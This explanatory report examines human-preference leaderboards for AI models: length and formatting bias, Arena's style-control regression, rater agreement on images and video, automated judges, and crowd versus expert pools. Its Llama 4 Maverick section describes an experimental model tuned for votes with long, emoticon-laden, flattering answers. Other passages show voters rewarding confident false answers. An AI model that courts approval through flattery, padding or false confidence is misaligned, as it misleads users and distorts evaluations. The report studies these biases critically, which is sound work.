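Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, had ten AI agents each train a chat model from the same starting point, then asked people to compare the results without seeing the names. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. The data-labelling company Scale AI found a similar pattern on its own leaderboard, Showdown. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models process.)

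Raters do not always favor longer responses. In *SocialArena* (2026), which tests models on role-play, the winner was longer in only 51% of comparisons. Raters there followed detailed criteria and had to justify each choice, which may have reduced any bias toward length. But role-play replies are also short, so raters had little extra length to reward.

None of these figures measures bias by itself. A stronger model may write longer answers and win because it is stronger, and a longer answer may contain something useful that the shorter one left out.

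### Style control, step by step

In August 2024 the researchers behind Chatbot Arena published a correction called style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes four features of each answer: its length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature f, the researchers compute the relative difference between the two answers,

(f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B).

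Dividing by the sum gives the same absolute difference more weight when the answers are short. A difference of 20 tokens becomes 20/60 = 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but 20/1,020 = 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens. The researchers then rescale each difference so that one unit is one standard deviation across all the votes. The four results are z₁ to z₄.

Next, they add these terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

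P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))).

A single logistic regression estimates the model scores s and the style coefficients γ together. It can separate a wordy model's score from the effect of length because each model's answers vary in length. Even a wordy model sometimes writes less than its opponent, and if it does worse in those votes, the estimated length coefficient rises. To rank the models with style held fixed, the analyst sets every z to zero and compares the scores s.

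The 2024 coefficient for length was 0.249. Being one standard deviation longer than its rival multiplied an answer's odds of winning by e^0.249 = 1.28, which turns an even match into a 56% win rate, or a 43-point lead. Suppose model i beats j in 60% of votes, a 70-point lead, and its answers are always longer by that amount. Length accounts for 0.249 of the 0.405 difference in log-odds. The remaining 0.156 is a 27-point lead, or a 54% win rate between answers of equal style.

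RSI Arena used the same method on its own votes, in two rounds. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
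| Bold | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

The RSI Arena estimates are rough because the two rounds had only 795 and 1,096 votes. Even so, lists mattered more in both rounds than on Arena in 2024, so coefficients from one set of models and voters may not apply to another. Long answers also tend to contain more lists, so the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 when LMSYS left length out of its regression.

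### What the correction changed

The models in the 2024 analysis are long superseded, but their changes in rank show how the correction works. LMSYS let models share a rank when the votes did not show a clear difference between them, so several started in sixth place.

| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
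| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

A version of GPT-4o stayed first throughout. Claude 3 Opus gained more from the formatting correction than from the length correction, although length had the largest coefficient. How far a model moves depends on both the coefficient and how much its answers differ in style from its opponents'.

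Arena's leaderboard has used style control by default since May 2025, according to RSI Arena's account. Arena publishes the text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without it, while the web development, image and video rankings have no style-controlled version. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 Arena returned the search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model by default, because style affected votes on search answers differently.

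Adding terms to the regression can also adjust for other shared biases. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from single-model chats that it had converted into blind comparisons partway through. Voters in these chats favoured the model on the left and models from the company that had supplied the earlier replies, so Arena added a term for each bias. Careless voting needs a different remedy. Since September 2025 Arena has removed votes from people whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous. This filter cannot detect a preference that most voters share, because their votes look normal.

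### Where style ends and quality begins

Style control removes the effect of anything that correlates with length, including quality. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that explains its steps is both longer and better. How much of the length coefficient comes from useful content and how much from padding can't be determined from the votes alone. Suppose that, of the 0.249 coefficient, 0.15 comes from useful content and 0.10 from padding. A model whose answers are one standard deviation longer than its rivals' then loses 43 points to the correction, including 26 that it had earned.

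Extra length probably helped one model in RSI Arena. After the first round, each agent received the votes on its own model and could train it further. This model's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its deficit against a reference model from Nvidia shrank from 207 points to 35, even after style control. The retraining may have improved other things too, but a 61-token answer often leaves out something the person needed.

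Formatting can also help readers. Numbered steps make a repair easier to follow, and a reader who wants one figure may find it sooner in bold. Some models on Showdown, including OpenAI's o3, often sent answers without proper formatting. Users liked these answers less, and Scale AI's correction for this raised the models' scores. The correction is fair to a model whose formatting failed for technical reasons, but voters had still received answers that were harder to read.

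Scale AI also corrected for loading time, because users tended to prefer the slower answer. The company suggests that people take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. But models that reason at length before answering are also slow, so the correction may penalise them for reasoning. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh.

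A model's rank can depend heavily on which features an analysis adjusts for. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs. Adjusting for formatting alone lowered OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by 19 places. Adjusting for length, vocabulary, readability and sentence structure as well lowered it by 48, and moved 36 models by at least ten places. In the fuller analysis, an increase of one standard deviation in vocabulary variety was associated with 17% higher odds of winning, the strongest positive association. The same increase was associated with 11% higher odds for bold text and 8% for length. Arena's four features do not include vocabulary, and it is debatable whether varied wording is style or good writing.

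If style control isolated substance, the adjusted ranking should match benchmarks with correct answers more closely than the raw ranking does. Zilinskas and colleagues tested this and found no evidence that it does, though a benchmark of exam questions is an imperfect test of how well a model explains to a child why the sky is blue. They recommend publishing the two rankings side by side. A model that does well in both is a safer choice than one whose place depends on the adjustment.

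### Changing the answers on purpose

All these analyses are observational, and LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials. For formatting, such a trial is simple in principle, since a researcher can remove the bold and headers from an answer without changing its words and show the two versions to different raters. Length is harder to test because extra words nearly always add content. Asking a model to rewrite its answer in another style does not solve the problem. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) found that changing one style trait shifts others, so an agent told to be concise may also seem less expert.

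Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance* (2025), deliberately added flaws to machine-generated answers and had crowd workers, experts and language models compare them. The judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. The result for short answers is ambiguous, because they may have omitted something important. The result for grammar is more troubling, because factual errors are more likely to mislead readers than grammatical mistakes are.

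### Tone, and the Maverick episode

Token and header counts do not measure whether an answer is cheerful, flattering or overconfident. To cover part of this gap, Arena introduced *Sentiment Control* in April 2025. A language model sorted the tone of responses into five classes, from very negative to very positive, and Arena added these classes and the number of emoji to its regression. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. These are raw win rates, so they may partly reflect cheerful models also being better ones. The classes also do not measure confidence, because a false claim in calm, assured prose would count as neutral.

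An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was among the models that fell after this adjustment. Meta had released Maverick that month for anyone to download. In its announcement, which the programmer Willison quotes in *Llama 4*, Meta advertised a leaderboard score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version". Tech Edition reported that this version had reached second place, but developers could not get it. Meta described it on its website as optimised for "conversationality".

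LMArena, as the site was then called, published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. The model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle with* (2025). A commenter on the blog of the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz joked that the way to win was to start by praising the user. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. The rules had not expressly forbidden customised versions, as heise online noted in *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name.

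The downloadable version of Maverick placed 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. We can't attribute the whole 30-place drop to style, because tuning a model for conversation may change the content of its answers as well as their style. But the drop shows how much a company can raise a model's ranking by training it for this kind of vote.

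LMArena changed its policy after the episode. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a company that wants a score published before a model's official release must now confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can evaluate it again. Companies may still test several variants privately before choosing one to release.

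### Surge AI's check of 500 votes

Surge AI examined 500 votes from the Arena leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. It argues that visitors skim for two seconds and reward length, formatting and confidence over accuracy. In one of its examples, the winning answer included the false claim that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The rectangular pan has an area of 117 square inches, nearly twice the round pan's area of about 64.

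Surge AI sells human rating, so it has a commercial interest in showing that unpaid votes are poor. The 52% disagreement rate is also hard to interpret, because the company does not report how often its own checkers agreed with one another. If either the voters or the checkers chose at random between two options, the two groups would disagree half the time, however careful the other group was. With 500 votes, 52% is within the margin of error of 50%. If two Surge AI checkers would agree on 90% of these items, the voters did no better than chance, but if they would agree on only 55%, the check reveals little about the voters. The figure would also mean less if many of the disagreements were between a tie and a preference. It is hard to reconcile with the good agreement between crowd votes and experts that Chiang and colleagues reported in 2024, although both the models and the voters had changed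 since then.

The two examples do not depend on the 52% figure, because anyone can check the area of a cake pan. They show that voters sometimes reward false answers, but not how often.

LMArena says in a 2025 statement of its general position, which was not a reply to Surge AI, that its votes are of high quality because they come from genuine interest. Voters are unpaid, judge answers to their own questions, and need not vote when unsure. LMArena says some are experts "you can't hire through labeling firms". These are good reasons to expect fewer careless votes than bored paid workers might cast. They protect less against a shared preference for confident answers, because someone who asks about cake pans usually doesn't know the answer and may sincerely prefer whichever response sounds more certain.

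## Disagreement about images and video

Voters have to weigh several qualities in a single vote even when they compare generated images or videos, which have no word count or headings to reward. Suppose someone asks for a video of a dog running on a beach. One clip shows a handsome dog in evening light, but its legs pass through each other. The other shows a plainer dog that runs properly. Two people can notice the same qualities in both clips and still vote differently because they weigh them differently.

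### What one vote combines

A rater comparing two generated images may consider whether each matches the prompt, has visible faults such as a sixth finger, and is pleasing to look at. For video, the rater may also consider motion. How much each criterion counts depends partly on the instructions. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) told raters to consider detail, artistry and aesthetics together, and not to judge only by how well the image fitted the text. In *TIT-Score*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) asked only which image followed the prompt more closely, using prompts that averaged more than 250 words. These instructions could lead raters to choose different images when the more attractive one shows the wrong scene.

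People's overall preferences can differ greatly from their judgments of how well an image matches its prompt. PickScore, HPSv2.1 and ImageReward are scoring models trained on people's overall votes. PickScore matches people's choices on 70.5% of the votes in its own dataset. When Wang and colleagues tested the three models on their prompt-match labels, leaving out ties, all three scored between 49% and 51%, which is about chance. Part of the reason is that the prompts were long, and such models lose much of the detail when they compress the text. The best method in the test reached about 66.5%. It had one model describe the image in words and another compare the description with the prompt.

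Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, had more than 40 AI researchers rate pairs of images overall and on six attributes. The overall ratings closely followed the ratings for aesthetics, style, composition, anatomy and visible artifacts, but not those for whether the requested objects were present. Parthasarathy et al. suggest that people care relatively little about the objects. Both images may also have usually contained them, in which case the pairs would rarely have differed on this attribute.

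A program can check whether an image meets some of a prompt's requirements. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, on prompts about coloured shapes, such as three red circles to the left of two blue squares. People and the program each checked one requirement per image and agreed on 454 of 508 images (89%), before the researchers used the human labels to adjust the program. The right answer can be unclear, for instance when a shape shades from purple into pink.

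The training improved counting and positioning, but on one prompt the generator drew a vase as a flat shape without shading. Raters still preferred the trained generator in 75% of comparisons on the prompt set that included the vase. A vote against it could mean the rater cared more about shading than counting, or that the generator had drawn the wrong number of objects.

Video generators have similarly uneven strengths. *WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026) used an LLM judge to score clips from six generators on 16 qualities. One generator, Hunyuan v1.5, scored nearly as high as the leaders for keeping subjects consistent (4.52 out of 5, against 4.59) but had the lowest score for physical mechanics (2.73). Raters comparing it with a rival might therefore disagree if some care more about faces staying the same throughout a clip and others about realistic motion.

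The agreement figures below are all for generated images and video. Votes on chat models that read images raise different questions. On Arena's vision leaderboard, visitors supply a picture and compare two written answers about it. Length and formatting can influence their votes, as they do for any text, and one answer may also be wrong, for example about what a receipt adds up to. The top places on this leaderboard can depend on very few votes.

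### What happens when ties are left out

To check whether people liked the results of their training, Li and colleagues asked three raters to compare the same 400 pairs of images. Each pair contained one image from a generator trained on shape prompts and one from a version without that training. Raters could call a tie. When two raters both chose an image, they agreed 83.8% of the time. With ties counted as a third label, agreement was 75.6% and Fleiss' kappa was 0.49.

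The published counts show where the difference comes from.

| Raters compared | Same image | Opposite images | One tie, one choice | Both tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 298 | 53 | 43 | 6 |
| 1 and 3 | 276 | 61 | 51 | 12 |
| 2 and 3 | 312 | 57 | 28 | 3 |
| Total | 886 | 171 | 122 | 21 |

Leaving out ties removes 143 of the 1,200 comparisons, and raters disagreed on 122 of those 143. The generators with shape training won about 72% of the decisive votes, so two raters voting at random at that rate would agree about 60% of the time. Without ties, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be roughly (0.84 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.60 instead of 0.49.

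The raters also differed in how often they called a tie. The counts imply that rater 1 called 48 ties, rater 3 called 27 and rater 2 only seven. Rater 1 also called a tie on six of the seven pairs that rater 2 called ties, when about one would be expected by chance. The two seem to have recognised the same close pairs, but rater 2 usually picked one of the two options anyway.

Some studies don't allow ties. If Li's three raters had tossed a coin whenever they wanted to call a tie, they would have agreed on about half of the 143 comparisons, and on 80% overall. The 80% is the fairest figure to compare with those studies.

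Raters preferred opposite options in 58% of the disagreements in this study, but in the comparison of chatbot answers by Casu and colleagues, most disagreements were between a tie and a preference. One reason for this difference may be that Li's raters called a tie in only 7% of their votes.

The choice of prompts probably raised agreement too. A fifth of the pairs used shape prompts, on which the generators with shape training received about 91% of the votes, counting ties as half. With votes that one-sided, raters could not have disagreed often. Agreement may well have been lower on prompts with no checkable answer.

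### Seven people watching video

To measure agreement on video, Inbasekar and colleagues had each of the six generators make one clip for each of 50 prompts. They then paired every two clips made from the same prompt, giving 750 pairs. Seven raters cast 2,696 votes, and three of them judged all 750 pairs. The voting buttons stayed locked for ten seconds so that people would watch before choosing. Raters could not declare a tie, and they had to say whether the clip they chose was much, clearly or slightly better.

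On average, two raters chose the same clip 66.9% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.273. In the image study, two raters agreed about 80% of the time. This doesn't prove that people disagree more about video, because the studies used different raters and the image study included easy prompts about shapes.

One rater judged all 750 pairs twice and made the same choice on 673 of them (89.7%). If every rater were that consistent, the calculation used earlier for text raters would imply that two raters shared a favourite on about 71% of pairs (0.71 × 0.897 + 0.29 × 0.103 ≈ 0.67). Most of their disagreement would then come from stable differences in preference.

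In the earlier study of people judging replies to their own questions, raters repeated only 68% of their choices, so inconsistency could explain much more of the disagreement. But the video rater who voted twice co-authored *WORLDJEN*, and someone who studies video generators is probably more consistent than an ordinary viewer. This rater may also have remembered some clips.

Raters differed even more in how they described the strength of a preference. The three who judged all 750 pairs marked 56.5%, 37.5% and 5.2% of them "much better". They saw the same clips, so the difference must come from how they used the label. Across all raters, the share ranged from 5.2% to 62.6%, but the rater with the highest share judged only 147 pairs, which may have been unusually clear.

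This matters when researchers weight votes by strength, but it does not affect the Bradley–Terry ratings, which use only the winner of each vote. For a separate score, Inbasekar and colleagues counted "much better" as 3, "clearly better" as 2 and "slightly better" as 1. On that scale, the 56.5% rater's average vote weighs 2.39 and the 5.2% rater's weighs 1.72. The first rater therefore has 39% more influence per vote, perhaps only because of a habit of choosing stronger labels. The same problem affects counts of sharply divided text items that depend on how many raters reported a significant preference.

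### Keeping only the pairs that raters agree on

One response to disagreement is to collect many votes on each pair and discard the pairs that divide people. Ma and colleagues did this for HPDv3, a dataset of 1.17 million comparisons between images. It covers 16 image generators and includes about 58,000 real photographs. Some labels came from users of the image generator Midjourney, who had picked favourites among their own results. For the rest, 9 to 19 recruited raters judged each pair.

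Twenty professional artists labelled 600 trial pairs, and prospective raters had to match their choices on at least 16 of 20 pairs before they could vote. This excludes people who click carelessly, but also attentive people who don't share the artists' taste.

When a pair receives up to 19 votes, a single careless vote has little effect on the result. In one published example, 19 people compared a photograph with a generated image, and about 95% of them chose the same image, although the fastest voter took less than a second.

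Ma and colleagues report a 90% agreement threshold for the dataset and say they trained their scoring model, HPSv3, on pairs with a confidence above 95%. They also report that "convergence" averaged 76.5%, compared with 59.9% for the previous version of the dataset. If every pair had met a 90% threshold, average agreement could not be 76.5%, so the 76.5% figure probably describes the votes before filtering.

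The figure is most likely the chance that two raters agree. It is unlikely to be the average size of the majority either, because if ten raters chose by coin toss, the majority would average 62%, which is more than the previous version's 59.9%. Confidence also isn't simply the share of votes, because a pair on which eight of nine raters (89%) agreed has a recorded confidence of 0.98.

Ma and colleagues state how many comparisons they kept, but not how many they discarded. With nine raters, a strict 90% threshold would require all of them to agree, because eight out of nine is only 89%. With 19 raters, it would require at least 18 to agree. The table shows how often a pair would meet this threshold, depending on how divided the whole rater pool is.

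| Share of the pool preferring the more popular image | Survives with 9 raters | Survives with 19 raters |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 4% | 1% |
| 80% | 13% | 8% |
| 90% | 39% | 42% |
| 95% | 63% | 75% |
| 98% | 83% | 95% |

Requiring nine unanimous votes leaves very clean labels. If 80% of the annotator pool prefers one image, a single vote has a one-in-five chance of favoring the other, while a unanimous vote of nine almost never does. But the requirement would discard 87% of such pairs, even though most people agree about them.

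We can estimate the total loss by assuming that raters split 95 to 5 on half the pairs and 75 to 25 on the other half. Two raters would then agree 76.5% of the time, which matches the most likely reading of HPDv3's agreement rate. With nine raters per pair, the threshold would discard about 65% of all pairs, and the more divisive pairs would fall from half of the dataset to about a tenth of what remains. The true loss could be quite different, because it depends on how opinion was spread.

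Filtering can change which generator appears better. Suppose that 95% of raters prefer generator i on 20% of prompts, 95% prefer generator j on another 10%, and only 60% prefer j on the remaining 70%. Across all votes, j wins 52.5%. With nine raters and a 90% agreement threshold, the filter removes nearly all the close comparisons, and i wins about 64% of those that remain. The filtered result correctly shows which generator more often wins by a clear margin, but someone choosing a generator for everyday use might be happier with j.

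Ma and colleagues used HPDv3 mainly to train HPSv3, so the filter did not directly decide a ranking. They also added 470,000 comparisons from two older datasets, which may have restored some of the disputed pairs. Close comparisons still matter, however, when HPSv3 ranks strong generators. On the researchers' own benchmark, HPSv3's average scores for the top four range from 10.26 to 10.55, while the much older Stable Diffusion 2 scores −0.24. Clear-cut pairs are enough to learn that Stable Diffusion 2 is worse, but they help less in ordering the top four.

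### Automated judges of images and video

HPSv3 chose the same image as the human label on 76.9% of HPDv3's test pairs. The 76.5% convergence among raters is probably too low a baseline for judging whether the model does as well as a person. That figure appears to describe agreement between individuals, while the model had to match a pooled label, and one person usually matches the majority more often than they match another person.

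In *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks*, Ge, Luo and colleagues (2025) compared general-purpose LLM judges with people. Five members of their research group ranked the outputs of eight generators on 200 prompts from social media. The researchers combined the five rankings into a consensus and measured each judge's agreement with it using Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement was 0.117 for GPT-4o, 0.083 for Gemini and 0.045 for Qwen.

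They reported agreement among the people with a different statistic, Kendall's W, which was 0.49. The average rank correlation between two of m raters is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), which for these five raters is (5 × 0.49 − 1)/4 = 0.36, or a tau of roughly 0.25. At that tau, two people would put about 62% of image pairs in the same order, while the best judge would order about 56% of pairs as the human consensus did, and the worst about 52%.

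The judges did worse even though a consensus should be easier to match than one person's opinion. The researchers broke ties between a judge's scores at random, which may explain some of the shortfall. Newer judges may do better than these models from 2024 and early 2025.

The three judges' scores correlated with one another at 0.48 to 0.63, which suggests that the judges shared tendencies that people did not. A majority vote of the three, which Ge and colleagues used for their main results, would not remove a shared bias.

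How well a judge did also depended on whose ranking it had to match. The three graduate students among the raters agreed closely, while the two undergraduates had noticeably different preferences. A team that recruited only one of these groups could therefore choose a different judge. There were only five raters, all working on the project, so we can't tell whether the difference reflects experience or individual taste.

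Parthasarathy and colleagues also found weak agreement between people and automated judges. Across nine judges, Cohen's kappa with people's overall ratings ranged from 0.045 to 0.176, with GPT-4o the highest. The ratings used a five-point scale, so a judge could choose the same image as a person and still disagree about how much better it was. Such differences lower correlation less than kappa, and GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.46.

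Most of the pairs in that study had only one human rater. For a subset, the researchers compared the ratings with those of college students and found kappas between 0.34 and 0.70 and correlations between 0.75 and 0.88, depending on the attribute. People therefore seem to have agreed with each other considerably more than the judges agreed with them, although the subset may not be typical.

GPT-4o agreed with people most on whether the requested objects were present (a kappa of 0.229), the attribute least related to people's overall ratings. Another judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave overall ratings that closely followed its object ratings. Such a judge could often choose the same winner as a person, because good generators tend to do well on everything, but it could disagree with that person when the more accurate image is uglier.

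Judges appear much more accurate when researchers compare whole rankings instead of individual labels. HPSv3's ranking of image generators had a correlation of 0.94 with the human ranking, although the model matched only 76.9% of individual labels. For video, Inbasekar and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash answer up to ten questions about each of the 16 qualities, averaged the scores and fitted a Bradley–Terry model. This ranked the six generators in the same order as the human votes, even though two people agreed on only 66.9% of individual pairs in that study.

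Matching the human order of all six generators is less impressive than it sounds, because the generators fell into three tiers, with two at the top, three in the middle and one far behind. Inbasekar and colleagues regard the order within each tier as uncertain and interpret the match as agreement about the tiers. A judge that got the tiers right and guessed the order within them would match the full human order one time in 12, and its rank correlation with that order would be at least 0.71.

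The judge also scored motion from about a dozen still frames taken from roughly the first two seconds of each clip, while the human raters watched the full five to eight seconds. If the dog's legs passed through each other near the end, a person could vote against the clip for that reason, but the judge's motion scores would not reflect it.

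## What changes when different people do the rating

Every published preference ranking comes from a particular pool of raters. Arena accepts votes from anyone who visits the site, and in 2024 Chiang and colleagues expected most visitors to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. To see whether such visitors vote as more careful raters would, they had experts relabel 160 randomly selected battles between GPT-4 Turbo and either Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo.

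The experts were graduate students at UC Berkeley. They did not know which model wrote which answer, checked facts with a search engine, and spent three to five minutes on each item. Crowd votes matched an expert's label 73% to 83% of the time, while the two experts matched each other 90% of the time on the Llama battles and 79% on the GPT-3.5 battles. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the crowd's shortfall to visitors who overlooked factual errors. They thought the experts disagreed with each other mainly on prompts with no right answer.

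These figures were the original case for trusting crowd votes, but GPT-4 Turbo won between 76% and 89% of the battles, depending on who judged. Two raters who both usually preferred it would often agree even if they noticed different things in the answers. The published win rates allow a rough correction for this chance agreement if ties are ignored.

| Opponent | Raters compared | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
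|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% | −0.07 |
| Llama 2 13B | Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% | 0.18 |
| Llama 2 13B | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.1% | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Crowd and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Crowd and expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 79.4% | 75.6% | 0.16 |

With so few items, each kappa could easily be off by 0.2 or more. The crowd did much better than random clicking, which would have matched the experts about half the time. But the study is better evidence that the crowd and experts favour the same model overall than that they favour the same answer to a given prompt. The crowd also saw a smaller difference between the models. GPT-4 Turbo's 81% win rate over Llama 2 13B among the crowd corresponds to a 254-point lead, while its win rates among the experts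 correspond to leads of 329 and 370.

### Two pools and one ranking

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared crowd and expert labels on a much larger set of items from MultiPref, one of the two datasets used earlier to study divided opinion. Two crowd workers and two screened experts labelled each of MultiPref's 10,461 comparisons among six models.

The experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of items. Each pool had only two raters, so when they disagreed there was no majority label. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 items where both crowd workers gave the same label and so did both experts. The crowd's label differed from the experts' on 23.6% of these items. The pools picked opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885, and on the other 14.4% one pool called a tie while the other picked a winner.

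Jha then ranked the six models twice, once from each pool's labels, and got the same order both times. MT-bench gave a similar result with six other models, rated by the benchmark's own authors and by experts they had recruited. On 246 items where each pool was unanimous, the two pools gave different labels 30.5% of the time and chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time, but the models ranked in the same order with either pool's labels.

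Restricting the analysis to unanimous items leaves out nearly three-quarters of MultiPref. To include those items, an analyst needs a rule for labelling a pool when its two raters disagree. The rules below that start with "A first" or "B first" use whichever of the two raters' labels comes earlier in the list.

| Rule for a split pool | Labels differ | Opposite winners | Models that change place |
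|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the item out | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Call it a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| A first, then B, then tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| B first, then tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| A first, then tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

Depending on the tie rule, the pools pick opposite winners in 2.5% to 29.8% of cases on the same votes, so a figure for disagreement between pools means little unless the tie rule is also reported. Jha attributes the one change in ranking to an imbalance in the data, where B labels outnumber A labels by 1.78 to 1. The opposite tie rule leaves the ranking unchanged.

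Even the 9.2% does not prove that experts and crowd workers have different standards. Suppose all four raters came from one population that splits 80 to 20 on every item, with no ties. Two of them would both choose the favourite with probability 0.64 and both choose the other answer with probability 0.04. Among items where each pair is unanimous, the pairs would name opposite winners

2 × 0.64 × 0.04 / (0.64 + 0.04)² = 11%

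of the time. Ordinary disagreement between individuals could therefore explain all the reversals. The MT-bench result also points that way, because two pools of knowledgeable people reversed each other about as often as experts and crowd workers did.

The models' win rates are better evidence of a real difference. Moving from expert to crowd labels changed them by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons, and by a rough estimate chance alone would produce shifts of about 1 point. The two groups of raters probably favour somewhat different models, but the effect is modest.

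### Why the order held, and when it would not

Two neighbouring models swap places if the change of pool moves them relative to each other by more than the gap between them. Jha puts the standard deviation of that relative movement at 2.6 points. If the movement follows a normal distribution, the chance that two models g points apart will swap is

P(swap) = Φ(−g / 2.6),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For the closest pair in the MultiPref ranking, g was 0.8, so the chance was Φ(−0.31) = 38%. At a gap of 4.3 points it falls to 5%.

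A longer ranking has more neighbouring pairs and usually smaller gaps. Jha took the range of win rates in the six-model ranking, about 20 points, and spread different numbers of models evenly across it. For K models, the chance that at least one changes place is roughly

1 − (1 − P(swap))^(K − 1).

| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that a given pair swaps | Chance that at least one model moves |
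|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 0.9997 |
| 50 | 0.4 points | 44% | almost 1 |

For a given number of models and range of scores, a ranking is least likely to change when the models are evenly spaced, because a few small gaps add more risk than a few large ones remove. The six real models had uneven gaps of 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Using those gaps in the formula raises the chance of at least one change from 0.28 to about 0.61, which suggests the identical rankings were somewhat lucky.

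Jha supports the 0.28 with a second calculation, which resampled the items many times and found a changed order in 28% of cases. The match looks like a coincidence, because resampling changes the items and keeps the same raters, while the formula estimates the effect of changing the rater pool. The second calculation also used gaps that the real ranking did not have.

The formula also assumes that the models' shifts are independent. If crowd workers like long answers more than experts do, the wordy models would all rise together under crowd labels and rarely overtake one another. The size of the shifts is uncertain too, because Jha estimated it from only six models. A 95% interval for the standard deviation of the shifts runs from about 1.2 to 4.7 points. At the low end, the chance of a change is 55% with ten models but still above 99% with twenty.

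Longer rankings may also cover a wider range of quality. If twenty models kept the 4-point gaps of the six-model case, the chance that at least one would move would be 70%, compared with 99.97% when they are crowded closer together. Rankings of leading models look more like the crowded case. In Arena's example from July 2025, first and tenth place were 63 rating points apart, or about 9 percentage points of win rate. A change of rater pool as large as the one in MultiPref would reorder those ten models about 98% of the time.

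Most such changes would be small, and a swap between fourteenth and fifteenth place hardly matters to a buyer. But with twenty evenly spaced models, the top two would have a one-in-three chance of trading places. Arena's published intervals account for sampling error in the votes it received, but not for how other people would have voted.

### Age, language and country

Rater pools can differ in other ways than the mix of experts and crowd workers, such as age. Suppose 60% of younger people and 45% of older people prefer model A to model B. If younger people make up 30% of the population, A would win 49.5% of a representative vote (0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.45). In a pool that is 80% young, A would win 57%.

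Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, measured such differences with 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain. They work for Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the choice of participants matters. Each participant talked with two of the study's 28 models at once, without seeing their names, and then compared them.

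On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so some of these differences must be due to chance. But the researchers recruited groups of similar size on all three dimensions, and chance alone is unlikely to make the differences by age twice as large as those by ethnicity.

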